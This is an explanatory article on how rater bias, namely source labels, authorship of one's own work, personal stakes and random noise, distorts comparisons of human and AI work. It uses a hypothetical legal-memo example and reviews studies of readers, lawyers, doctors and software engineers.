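# How self-interest and knowledge of the source distort comparisons of human and AI work

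## What does a comparison of human and AI work measure?

Many claims that an AI model matches professionals, or falls short of them, come from experiments in which people, called raters, judge the quality of human and AI work on the same task. A rater's verdict depends on the work, but it can also depend on what the rater knows or guesses about who made it, and on what the rater stands to gain from the result.

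In an invented case, a tenant wants to leave a commercial lease two years early, and a law firm needs a memo on whether the contract allows it. One of the firm's lawyers writes one, and an AI model writes another from the same documents. A lawyer from outside the firm receives both as plain files labeled only A and B, and decides that B, which the model wrote, is better. The natural reading is that the model wrote the better memo, perhaps because it caught a notice deadline that A missed.

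Suppose each file now has a line at the top saying who wrote it. The analysis is unchanged, but the rater may check B's citations more suspiciously than A's, or may be impressed that a machine produced B at all. In another version, the labels are removed and the rater is the lawyer who wrote A. She recognises her own sentences and remembers why she ordered the argument as she did, so a choice that looks odd to a stranger looks sensible to her. The rater could also be a lawyer who wrote neither memo but whose firm may buy the model. A win for B helps him if he has argued for the purchase, while a win for A helps him if he thinks he will lose his job because of it. All four versions record only whether the rater chose A or B.

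### How raters reach a verdict

Some work needs no rater, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program against a set of tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* (2026) names this ease of checking as a property shared by mathematics and programming. Legal memos are harder to check, since two good memos on the same lease may have hardly a sentence in common. A program that counted the words each shared with a model answer could give one of them an undeservedly low score. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, describe the same difficulty across research on long texts: the tasks lack reference answers, automatic metrics work poorly, and researchers still treat human judgement as the gold standard. Some researchers now use an AI grader, an AI model that judges work in place of a human rater, but they still rely on people to check how well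 it judges. The human ratings are often poorly documented, and only around half of the papers that Mei and colleagues analysed included the guidelines for the rating task.

In scale rating, a rater scores each memo separately, say from 1 for horrible to 5 for perfect, an example given in *Text Generation* (2024), a review of the field. In a pairwise comparison, the rater says which of two works on the same task is better. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a paper on judging chatbot conversations, makes the usual argument for pairs, that scoring requires the rater to hold one standard steady from the first item to the last and choosing between two items does not. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, offers some evidence for this. Its reliability coefficient, on which 1 means perfect consistency between raters, was 0.62 for scale ratings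 and 0.77 for pairs. That result may not apply to legal memos, though, and *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a comparison in which the two methods ranked systems very similarly. Pairs also don't record how much better one work is, so a memo that wins on a slightly clearer heading counts the same as one that saves the client from a lawsuit.

The win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons in which raters prefer the AI's work, but it can change depending on how ties are counted. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of memos, each with one by a lawyer and one by a model, and the model wins 40, ties 15 and loses 45. Its win rate is 40% if only wins count and 55% if ties count as well. The first figure supports a headline that lawyers still beat the model, and the second supports one that the model does at least as well as lawyers in most cases. According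 to the research group Epoch AI, both kinds of figure appear on the public leaderboard for GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare AI models' work with that of experienced people in their own occupation.

The human baseline is the human work or score that the AI has to beat. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes taking it from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the model with the same instructions and tools. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. A model could easily beat the first group at lease memos and lose to the second. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people formed the baseline, what qualifications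 they had, how they were recruited and how long they had for the task. In a single pairwise comparison, the baseline is only one memo that one lawyer wrote on one day.

Inter-rater agreement is how often two raters reach the same verdict on the same comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues code a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and define the agreement between two raters' verdicts H₁ and H₂ as

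1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so two matching verdicts count as 1, a tie against a win or a loss counts as a half, and opposite preferences count as 0. The average in their data was 71%. For scale, two raters who flipped coins and never called a tie would reach 50%.

### Four influences and a random term

It helps to write the rater's leaning as a sum. Let M be the number of points, on a ten-point scale, by which the rater puts the model's memo ahead of the lawyer's:

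M = Q + L + O + S + e

Q is the difference in quality, as judged by a careful rater who doesn't know who made each work and has no interest in the outcome. Besides correctness, the professionals in GDPval often weighed structure, style, format and relevance. L is the label effect, the change in the rating of the same work caused only by a source label, which says, truly or falsely, that a human or an AI made it. O is the ownership effect, the extra value people give a work because they made it themselves. S is the effect of the rater's stake, which is anything the rater gains or loses from the result, such as pay, status or job security. The last term, e, is random disagreement.

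In an example with invented numbers, the model's lease memo is better than the other memo by one point. If labeling it as AI work lowers its score by half a point, it still wins. If instead the rater wrote the other memo and her attachment to it raises its score by a point and a half, the model's memo loses by half a point.

A pairwise comparison records only which memo came out ahead, so the effect of a given bias on the win rate depends on how close the memos' scores are. A half-point penalty for AI reverses every verdict in which the model leads by less than half a point and changes no others. Few verdicts are that close when models are far behind or far ahead of professionals, so the win rate hardly changes. It can change a lot when the two are near parity, which is also when people argue most about the number.

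The sum is a simplification, partly because its terms interact. The lawyer whose firm may buy the model can't favour it unless he can tell which memo it wrote. A source label therefore triggers whatever he feels about AI in general and also lets him see which memo it is in his interest to favour. So if an experiment measures the label's effect on people with nothing at stake, the results may not apply to people whose jobs are in question.

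### Noise and bias

Another outside lawyer, given the same two unlabelled memos, may well choose A. She doesn't know who wrote them, wrote neither herself and has nothing to gain from the choice. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call this kind of variation noise, as when two doctors give different diagnoses to identical patients. It is larger than most people expect. In their summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein cite a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and the average difference between two randomly chosen judges was three and a half years.

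Bias is error in a consistent direction. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, distinguishes it from random error in its handbook by imagining many repeats of the same study. Bias makes their results wrong on average, while random error makes their results vary from one repeat to the next.

Suppose a memo deserves 6 out of 10. Five noisy raters give it 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and their errors cancel out, so the average is 6. Five equally noisy raters who each take off a point for AI authorship give it 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the average is 5. If five raters all give it 5, they agree perfectly, but their average is still a point too low. High inter-rater agreement is evidence against noise, but it doesn't rule out a prejudice that the raters share.

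Collecting more verdicts reduces noise but not bias. If the memos are evenly matched and nobody calls a tie, the model's true win rate is 50%, and a study with 100 comparisons will find a rate between 45% and 55% about two times in three. With 2,500 comparisons, the range shrinks to between 49% and 51%. But if a dislike of AI leads raters to pick the model's memo only 40% of the time, the larger study will find a rate close to 40%, and its narrow margin of error will make that wrong result look reliable.

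Random rating errors bias a win rate towards 50%. Suppose the model's memo is better in 80 of 100 pairs, and raters pick the wrong memo one time in five, at random. They credit the model with 64 of the 80 pairs it should win and 4 of the 20 it should lose, so its win rate is 68%. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce this bias, but adding more raters per pair does. With three independent raters and a majority vote, the win rate in this example would be about 74%.

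All this assumes that one memo really is better, but raters may want different things. Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into differences in overall severity, differences in the same person's judgments from day to day, and differences in personal values and tastes, which are often the largest part. A pairwise comparison removes differences in severity, since a harsh rater is harsh to both memos. It does not remove the effect of taste, and neither does averaging when a whole group of raters shares the same taste.

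*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) shows that the result of a comparison can depend on who is judging. In the study, 28 readers from American graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers chose between short literary passages without knowing who had written them. Some were by trained writers and the rest by three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers' odds of picking the AI passage as better written were about an eighth of their odds of picking the human one. The general readers' odds of picking the AI passage were 1.82 times their odds of picking the human one, and they chose it in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, the trained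 readers favoured the AI text as well. The general readers barely agreed among themselves about writing quality. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level of chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained readers. Their individual verdicts were therefore mostly noise, although they had a clear preference as a group.

It's hard to call either group mistaken. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a closely related experiment that collected reasons along with verdicts. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and whether a passage was easy to follow, while trained writers wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Q in the sum above therefore depends on whose judgement counts. Researchers decide this when they recruit their raters, whether or not they say so. A win rate among senior lawyers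 may not hold among the clients who read the memos.

### What blinding can hide

Blinding means keeping raters from knowing who or what made the work they judge. The practice is much older in medicine. *Reporting Methods of Blinding in Randomized Trials Assessing Nonpharmacological Treatments* (Boutron, Guittet and colleagues, 2007) cites a trial in which only the neurologists who knew which patients had received the treatment saw a benefit.

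Blinding raters to the source hides whether a human or an AI made the work, while blinding them to the individual author hides which human or which AI model made it. In the law firm, a rater who knows only that memo A is by "a lawyer" has no particular loyalty to it, but one who recognises a colleague's turns of phrase learns both the author and the source, even without a label. A rater whose firm is negotiating with one AI company has a stake in that company's model and perhaps none in its rivals'. Deleting names may not be enough to hide the model, either. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but left the content unchanged, and Grok's output occasionally identified it by name.

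Blinding to the hypothesis hides what the study is trying to find out. A lawyer who hears that the firm wants to know whether AI can replace junior staff will probably start looking for the AI memo, and knows what a vote for it would mean. Study details that give away the researchers' hypothesis can sway raters, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*. Medical researchers sometimes hide the hypothesis with a cover story. In one trial that Boutron and colleagues describe, two observers scored videos of newborn babies during a painful procedure, believing that the researchers were testing how well their scores agreed. Only 12 of 123 trial reports that described a blinding method mentioned keeping the hypothesis from participants. This protection can work even when the others fail. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points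 out that patients who know which treatment they are getting can still be unaware of what the trial is meant to show. Likewise, lawyers who can spot AI prose need not know that the study is about AI, particularly if some of the pairs contain two human memos.

A report that calls a comparison "blind" is therefore incomplete unless it states who was blinded and to what. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting medical trials, directs researchers to state who was blinded. Its list of people who might be blinded includes those who assess the outcome, as raters do in comparisons of human and AI work.

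Hiding the source removes the label effect only to the extent that raters don't guess who made the work. Such a guess, called perceived authorship, can affect a rating just as a label does. If a rater who dislikes AI mistakes the lawyer's memo for the model's, the rater will mark down the lawyer. Raters with a stake in the result still have that stake when the source is hidden, but they no longer know which verdict would serve it. Hiding the source doesn't change the effects of taste and noise.

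Blinding is a poor tool against the ownership effect, because people recognize their own work. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people write down ideas and one-sentence explanations, some alone and some with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini, and tested their memory about a week later. Participants had about a 98% chance of remembering that they had worked on a sentence they produced entirely alone, and an 88% chance when the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the wording. They also claimed to remember roughly a quarter of the sentences they had never seen, so a lawyer could in principle feel attached to a memo that isn't hers.

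The simpler remedy is to keep people from rating their own work. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers both wrote and rated passages, and the researchers made sure that none of them rated their own.

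## How much does a source label change the rating of the same work?

Researchers measure the label effect, L in the sum above, by changing the label on the same work. They randomly split readers into three groups and show them all one text, with no source label for the first group, the true label for the second, and a false label for the third. Random assignment should make the groups about equally harsh and equally fond of AI, so a clear gap between their average ratings must come from the label.

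Suppose readers give the lawyer's lease memo 7 out of 10 and the model's memo 6, each under its true label. Only the lawyer's memo carries the human label, so nobody can tell how much of the one-point gap comes from quality and how much from the label. Now suppose a new group of readers, told that a lawyer wrote the model's memo, gives it 6.6. The text is the same, so the 0.6-point rise is the label effect. The remaining 0.4 points are the gap between the two memos when both carry a human label.

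The unlabelled group helps to show which label changes the rating. If that group gives the model's memo 6.5, the AI label lowers its rating by half a point and the human label adds almost nothing. If the group gives it 6.1, most of the effect is extra credit for human work. These two effects are hard to separate in practice, partly because readers who see no label still assume something about the author.

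### Swapped labels in pairwise comparisons

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, ran the experiment with pairs of texts, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1 8B, all models from 2024 or earlier. Raters chose the more readable of two Wikipedia introductions, the clearer of two news summaries or the more persuasive of two short arguments. They were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online work platform, and gave 16,200 verdicts in all. They had to pick one text from each pair, and the table shows how often they chose the AI's.

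| Task | No source labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Summarising | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

When the rephrasings were correctly labelled, the human ones won nearly twice as often as the models' did. Taken alone, that result would suggest that people write better, but the same texts would suggest the opposite with the labels swapped. The paper reports changes in preference as proportions of the starting figure, so its 32.9% rise for the human rephrasings is a rise of 16 percentage points.

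Several features of the experiment probably made the effect large. The texts were close to evenly matched, so even a small bias could reverse many verdicts. Both labels were on the screen at once, which could encourage raters to choose between "human" and "AI" as well as between the two paragraphs. Raters also earned between 42 and 60 cents a comparison, and the researchers discarded only answers that took less than 20 seconds, so some raters may have barely read the texts and relied mostly on the labels.

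Raters in the unlabelled condition were also thinking about authorship, because they first had to guess which text a person had written. They guessed wrong about half the time for rephrasing and persuasion, and 43% of the time for summaries, so most of them couldn't have reliably penalised the AI text.

A later study found an effect in the same direction. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) showed people answers to popular questions, some written by people and some by language models, and told half of the participants where each answer came from. Participants generally preferred the AI answers, but the preference was significantly smaller among those who knew the source.

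### Credit for humans or a penalty for AI?

These experiments don't show whether the AI label lowers a rating or the human label raises it. A pairwise comparison can't separate the two, because a bonus for one text has the same effect on the verdict as a penalty for the other.

The main argument for a human bonus comes from a 2023 experiment on short advertisements and campaign messages. The texts came from four sources: ten professional content creators at a large consulting firm, ChatGPT-4, professionals who started with ChatGPT-4's draft, and ChatGPT-4 working with a professional's draft. The researchers then recruited 1,203 people online to rate the texts, and each person saw texts from only one source. The researchers told a baseline group nothing about humans or AI. They told a partially informed group about the four sources, but not which one the texts came from. They told a fully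 informed group the source of every text it rated.

The researchers compared ratings of the same text with and without its true source label. Knowing that a human expert had written a text raised satisfaction with it by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and raised the amount people said they would pay for it by about 20%. Knowing that ChatGPT-4 had written or helped to write a text made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that people favour human work but don't mark down AI work. People who knew the source still rated ChatGPT-4's copy as highly as the experts' or higher.

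The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Each combination of source and information had only about 100 raters. If raters' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, two random groups of 100 would typically differ by about 0.1 points by chance, which is as large as the satisfaction effect. The paper also reports a change of 0.013 points as statistically significant, which suggests that its margins of error are too narrow. The evidence for the willingness-to-pay result is stronger.

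The human label named experts from one of the world's best consulting firms, so the bonus may partly reflect the firm's prestige. The researchers argue that prestige can't explain it, because the partially informed group also knew about the experts and didn't give higher ratings. But people in that group couldn't tell which texts the experts had written, so they couldn't favor those texts.

A much larger project points towards a penalty for work labelled as AI-written. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans (*Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, 2026), reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Most of the experiments used poems or stories that ChatGPT had written. Some readers were told that the author was an AI, and others that it was a person. Ratings were 6.2% lower on average under the AI label,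 according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works.

The paper's basic comparison is between an AI label and a human label, with no unlabelled group. Despite the paper's title, that comparison can't show on its own that the whole gap is a penalty for the AI label rather than partly a bonus for the human one. But the wording of the human label makes a large bonus less likely. In most of the experiments, it described the author as "a participant in a prior study", who lacks the standing of a consulting firm's best writers.

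In the last experiment, the researchers replaced the AI stories with five winners of a magazine's short story competition. Readers who were told that an AI wrote the stories rated their appeal 0.39 points lower than readers who were told that a person wrote them. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on flaws in AI prose, and raters can also penalize human work that they mistake for an AI's.

*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) provides more direct evidence that AI labels lower ratings. In its experiment on argumentative essays and creative stories, disclosing that the writer had used AI reduced average quality ratings, especially when the AI had supplied new content. Disclosure also often increased disagreement among raters.

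The two positions may be compatible. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) asked readers of short stories how long a story had taken to write. For the same AI-written stories, the typical estimate was 148 minutes under a human label, 75 minutes with no label and 6 minutes under an AI label. Readers without a label evidently tended to imagine a human author. An AI label therefore changes their assumptions more than a human label does, so the label effect will look like a penalty for AI work. If readers come to expect AI authorship by default, the same preference will look like a bonus for human work. When both works in a comparison carry labels, only the total gap between the effects of the two labels matters.

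### Remedies that failed

Raj and colleagues spent most of their 16 experiments trying to make the penalty go away. They first varied the writing, but the penalty didn't reliably differ between poetry and prose or between first and third person. In one experiment it seemed smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people, but a follow-up with 3,510 readers didn't confirm this.

In an experiment with 3,590 readers, some were asked to judge a piece for its artistry and others for its objective quality and coherence. The label penalty was about the same in both groups. This suggests that asking raters to stick to the merits may not control the label effect, although the experiment tested the "objective" instruction on fiction, not on something like a legal memo.

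Readers who first read an article about the impressive emotional or cognitive abilities of AI systems still marked down AI-labelled writing as much as other readers did. In another experiment, giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger. Two further experiments with about 900 readers each did not reproduce that increase, but readers in both still rated writing lower when it was labelled as AI.

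Readers of the prize-winning stories found them less appealing by almost the same amount whether they were told that a person had written them using an AI model (0.390 points) or that an AI had written them alone (0.393 points). In the advertising experiment, however, disclosing that people and ChatGPT-4 had worked together made no significant difference. Differences between fiction and advertising may explain this, but the advertising groups were also too small to rule out a modest penalty.

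### Null and mixed results

Todasco and Cesare's study reports the clearest null result. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words in May 2025, and assigned each reader to see one of them credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", credited to Claude, or with no author line. On an index that averaged creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories scored 4.72 out of 7 under the human label, 4.52 under the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was statistically significant.

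Only 254 readers remained after exclusions. The reported means and spreads give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.6 points for the human-label rating minus the AI-label rating. From a rating of 4.72, the 6.2% drop that Raj and colleagues found would be 0.29 points. That is well inside the interval, so the result is compatible with both an effect of that size and no effect. Todasco and Cesare say their sample was too small to detect small effects.

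The study also shows how an average near zero can hide real effects. Readers with unfavourable views of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried an AI label, while those with favourable views showed no such difference. A panel of AI enthusiasts and a panel of sceptics could therefore give the same labelled work quite different scores. Also, 43 of the original 300 participants couldn't correctly recall who the author was supposed to be, which matters for anyone designing such a test. A single line above a story is easier to miss than the two side-by-side labels in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

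Raj and colleagues also had weaker results in some experiments. In one with 2,755 readers, the label had a significant baseline effect on ratings of enjoyment but not on ratings of quality or creativity. In another, 864 readers could give up a ten-cent bonus to read one more piece, and the label made no significant difference to how many did.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found a similar split between opinions and behaviour. They gave 654 people a short story labelled as human or AI work, asked for their assessment, and measured how much money and effort they would spend to finish reading it. People said they preferred human stories, but most put in the same time and money whatever the label (Johnson 2025, *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*). A label may thus change what people say about a work more than how much they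 want it. Labels can still bias capability comparisons, because those comparisons record what people say.

The newest large experiment, *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, August 2026), again finds an effect. Readers rated a story higher for both quality and engagement when they believed a person had written it. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg had 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and some of the labels were false. Readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). In two further studies, readers did no better than chance at telling the human stories from ChatGPT's.

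The AI's 6% lead on quality is about the size of the average label effect that Raj and colleagues measured. If both figures applied to the same comparison, labeling each work with its true source would roughly eliminate the AI's lead.

### Why does the label change the rating?

Source labels may affect ratings by changing how much effort people think went into a work. People often treat the time spent on a work as a sign of its quality, and in Todasco and Cesare's study, readers' estimates of the writing time were about 23 times as high under the human label as under the AI label. Among readers who saw the AI label, those who imagined more effort also tended to enjoy the story more, with a correlation of 0.37. But liking a story may instead lead readers to assume that it took longer to write. Average ratings also showed no detectable change despite the large difference in perceived effort,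 which is evidence against effort having a strong effect.

Raj and colleagues favour the explanation that an AI label makes writing seem less authentic, or genuine. In a combined analysis of eight of their experiments, summarised in *The authenticity penalty*, the label lowered evaluations by 0.327 points. A drop in perceived authenticity accounted for 0.292 points, and the remaining 0.034 was not distinguishable from zero. AI-assisted and fully AI-written stories received the same penalty, which fits this explanation better than one based on effort, because readers would presumably think a person working with an AI had put in more effort than an AI working alone.

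Still, the researchers measured authenticity but didn't manipulate it. Readers who have just heard that a machine wrote a story may call it inauthentic because of what the word means to them, so their authenticity ratings may partly restate the label. In individual experiments, perceived effort, emotional response and the author's supposed understanding of human feelings could also account statistically for the effect. To separate these possible causes, researchers would have to vary them independently of the label, for instance by telling some readers that the AI's text went through forty drafts.

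A third possibility is that people expect AI text to contain errors. Zhu and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the effect was as strong for rephrasing and summarising as for persuasion, where invented facts are more likely. They also checked a sample of the AI texts and noticed no invented facts, but this is weak evidence because raters can expect errors that aren't there. Raj and colleagues provide stronger evidence, since they found a penalty for poems and fiction, and a poem has few facts to get wrong.

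Zhu and colleagues suspect that wounded human pride causes the penalty instead. Raj and colleagues tested a similar idea in two experiments by asking readers how much AI writing threatened their identity, but the answers did not explain the penalty. Most of those readers presumably don't write for a living, so the finding is weak evidence about people who do.

### What general readers leave open

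Nearly all of these raters were members of the public who signed up on online platforms and judged short texts for a small fee. They may not represent the public well, because users of such platforms tend to be fairly comfortable with technology, as Dolan notes in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026). Most of the evidence also concerns fiction, where the idea of a human author is part of the appeal. The largest set of experiments ended in mid-2024, when AI writing was less familiar than it is now.

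It's therefore risky to subtract 6% from a professional's score, or 16 percentage points from a labelled win rate, as if these effects were constant. A lawyer who can check a lease memo against the contract has evidence about its quality that a casual reader lacks, which leaves less room for the label to change her rating. But she may also have seen AI models invent case citations. An AI label would then give her a reason to doubt every reference in the memo, though the same label means little to a reader of short stories.

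## Do professionals mark down work they believe an AI made?

Experiments show that source labels can sway professionals too, although some of the more recent ones found no effect.

### Lawyers and swapped labels

In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) asked 33 lawyers and 42 law students in Czechia to rate two one-page documents in which a tenant acknowledges a debt for unpaid rent. People had written both documents, which were about 200 and 250 words long. For each participant, coloured headers and footers marked one document as AI-generated and the other as human-crafted. About half of the participants saw the labels swapped.

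On a scale from 1 to 5, the documents averaged 4.69 for correctness when labelled as human work and 4.21 when labelled as AI work. The average fell from 4.50 to 4.00 for the shorter document and from 4.87 to 4.44 for the longer one. Of the 75 participants, 35 scored the human-labelled document higher for correctness, 7 scored the AI-labelled one higher, and 33 scored them equally. The AI-labelled document therefore won 9% of these pairwise comparisons, or 53% if ties count as wins. If the 42 people with a preference had split evenly, the two figures would have been 28% and 72%.

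The gap was slightly larger for language quality, at 4.55 against 3.97. Participants' comments suggest that the label affected how they judged wording, structure and detail. They complained about these more often under the AI label, but nobody complained under either label that a document failed to meet the legal requirements or wouldn't have its intended legal effect. Czech law sets out what an acknowledgement of debt must contain, so a lawyer can check a document against those requirements, but whether a sentence sounds professional is a matter of judgement. Comparisons of longer professional work leave plenty of room for such judgements.

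The experiment probably shows a larger effect than most raters would produce in practice. The questionnaire repeated the labels in its questions, such as how correct "the AI-generated document" was, so participants could easily see what the study was about. The experiment had no unlabelled group, so it could not separate a penalty for AI work from a bonus for human work. The documents were also much simpler than a legal memo. The survey ran in January and February 2024 and did not ask participants how much they had used AI.

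### Doctors and the memory of errors

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran a similar experiment before chatbots were in wide use. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading X-rays. Each X-ray came with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system called CHEST-AI, and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both groups read that their source had a track record on a par with experts in the field.

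Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from a human. Part of that gap may have little to do with the advice itself, because the rating averaged four questions. Two asked how much the doctor trusted the source and whether the doctor would consult it again, which someone who distrusts AI could answer without looking at an X-ray.

The label made no detectable difference to the doctors' diagnoses, and they followed wrong advice about as readily from either source. Similarly, general readers said they preferred human stories but paid as much to finish AI ones.

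The penalty disappeared when the researchers used the same X-rays again. In Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 223 doctors rated the advice, and the label moved the average by no more than 0.04 points among either radiologists or other doctors. (The abstract says that physicians rated AI advice higher, but the estimate in the results is 0.03 points and is indistinguishable from zero.)

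Two of the eight suggestions in the earlier experiment were wrong, while all of those in the follow-up were right. For correct advice presented in the same way, the AI's average rating rose from 4.96 in the earlier experiment to 5.28 in the follow-up, while the human's hardly changed, from 5.28 to 5.26. Doctors may therefore hold mistakes against an AI more than against a colleague, and then trust even its correct advice less. But this compares two groups of volunteers recruited two years apart, and nobody randomly assigned doctors to see errors. If the explanation is right, a rater who judges a long series of labelled works could become harsher on the AI's as its mistakes accumulate.

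### A null result from five doctors

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' ratings of AI answers with and without blinding. In the unblinded stage, doctors at an Israeli hospital put 25 questions about real patients to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, and rated the answers. In the blinded stage, they rated answers to 25 new questions without knowing whether each came from one of these systems or a human researcher. The AI answers had a median score of 4 out of 5 in both stages, with no statistically significant difference between them (p = 0.90).

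That p-value means that if blinding made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one nine times in ten. It does not mean there is a 90% chance that blinding makes no difference. A study can get such a result because there is no effect or because it can't detect one, and this study had little chance of detecting one.

The 150 ratings of AI answers reflect the habits of only five doctors. The doctors rated different questions in the two stages, and the answers differed too. Among the citations that existed, 99% were relevant in the unblinded stage and 86% in the blinded one. The unblinded stage included no human answers, so it can't show whether doctors who know the source favour a person's work over a model's.

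The doctors wrote the prompts in the unblinded stage, with up to ten questions per case for each model, while researchers did the prompting in the blinded stage. If the doctors felt some attachment to answers they had worked to obtain, this ownership effect could have raised the unblinded scores and hidden a penalty for AI. According to the paper's own calculation, 25 matched pairs can reliably reveal a difference of 0.52 points or more if scores vary by about one point. The label effect on correctness among the Czech lawyers and students was 0.48, just below that threshold. Rating three AI answers per question adds some precision but doesn't increase the number of doctors.

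When they weren't told who wrote each answer, the doctors rated the human answers higher for reliability, new information and clarity, although the overall scores didn't differ significantly. They knew that a person had written one answer in each set of four, so they may have been guessing which.

### Programmers who use AI themselves

In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), software engineers reviewed identical code with different descriptions of how its author had made it. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated that person's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

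Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) found, in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, that almost all of that penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. Among them it was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among the 41% of reviewers who had.

Butler and colleagues then ran their own experiment at Microsoft in October and November 2025. Each of 447 engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of them with deliberate bugs. The researchers randomly labelled each piece as written with or without AI, and its author as an entry-level or principal engineer.

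Stating that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or the author. The estimated penalty to the author's competence rating was 0.03 on a standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval from a penalty of 0.13 to a bonus of 0.06. This interval excludes the penalty that Acar and colleagues found. Of the engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves.

The rank label did change the ratings. The same code scored about 0.15 higher on the standardised scale when it was attributed to a principal engineer rather than a beginner, so the experiment could detect a modest label effect. But the engineers may have overlooked the AI label more often than the rank label. The AI label was part of a short message about the code, and the researchers didn't check whether each participant had noticed it. Some clearly had, because 28 of 238 comments on AI-labelled code mentioned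 AI, compared with 7 of 236 on code without that label.

Both experiments also tested a milder label than the one in a comparison of human and AI work. They credited the code to a person who had used AI, so a person was still responsible for it. Engineers who don't mind a colleague using AI could still mark down code they believe an AI made on its own. Butler and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study from before large language models in which reviewers rejected more of the patches labelled as machine-made.

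Labels can also change how people review work. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 32 participants, reviewers spent longer on code labelled as AI-generated but didn't examine it more thoroughly. In *Human or machine?*, a study of how people correct draft translations, participants made an average of 7.5 revisions to texts labelled as AI work and 6.4 to texts labelled as human work. They also scored the AI-labelled texts lower for quality, at 12.35 out of 15 compared with 13.67 for the human-labelled texts.

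### Does expertise shrink the effect?

The table shows how much higher professionals and students rated work under a human label, or a label stating that its author hadn't used AI, than under an AI label. A negative number means the AI label raised ratings.

| Study | Raters | Advantage of the human or no-AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Harasta and colleagues, 2024 | 33 lawyers | 0.31 points of 5 (correctness) |
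| | 42 law students | 0.62 points of 5 (correctness) |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | 138 radiologists | 0.53 points of 7 |
| | 127 other doctors | 0.22 points of 7 |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2023 | 106 radiologists | −0.02 points of 7 |
| | 117 other doctors | 0.04 points of 7 |
| Butler and colleagues, 2026 | 447 engineers | 0.03 standardised units (author's competence) |

Two comparisons conflict on whether expertise reduces the gap, and neither is reliable. The lawyers' gap was half the size of the students', but that difference was well within the range of chance (p = 0.22). The radiologists' gap in 2021 was more than twice that of the less specialised doctors. Gaube and colleagues analysed those two groups separately and didn't test the difference, but their standard errors imply that it was 0.31 points, give or take about 0.22.

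The radiologists were much better at telling wrong advice from correct advice. They rated wrong advice a full point lower, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower. So the radiologists evidently paid attention to the content, yet they still rated the same content lower when it was attributed to an AI. Expertise doesn't seem to stop a rater from also judging the source. Experts may even have firmer opinions than novices about what a machine can do in their field.

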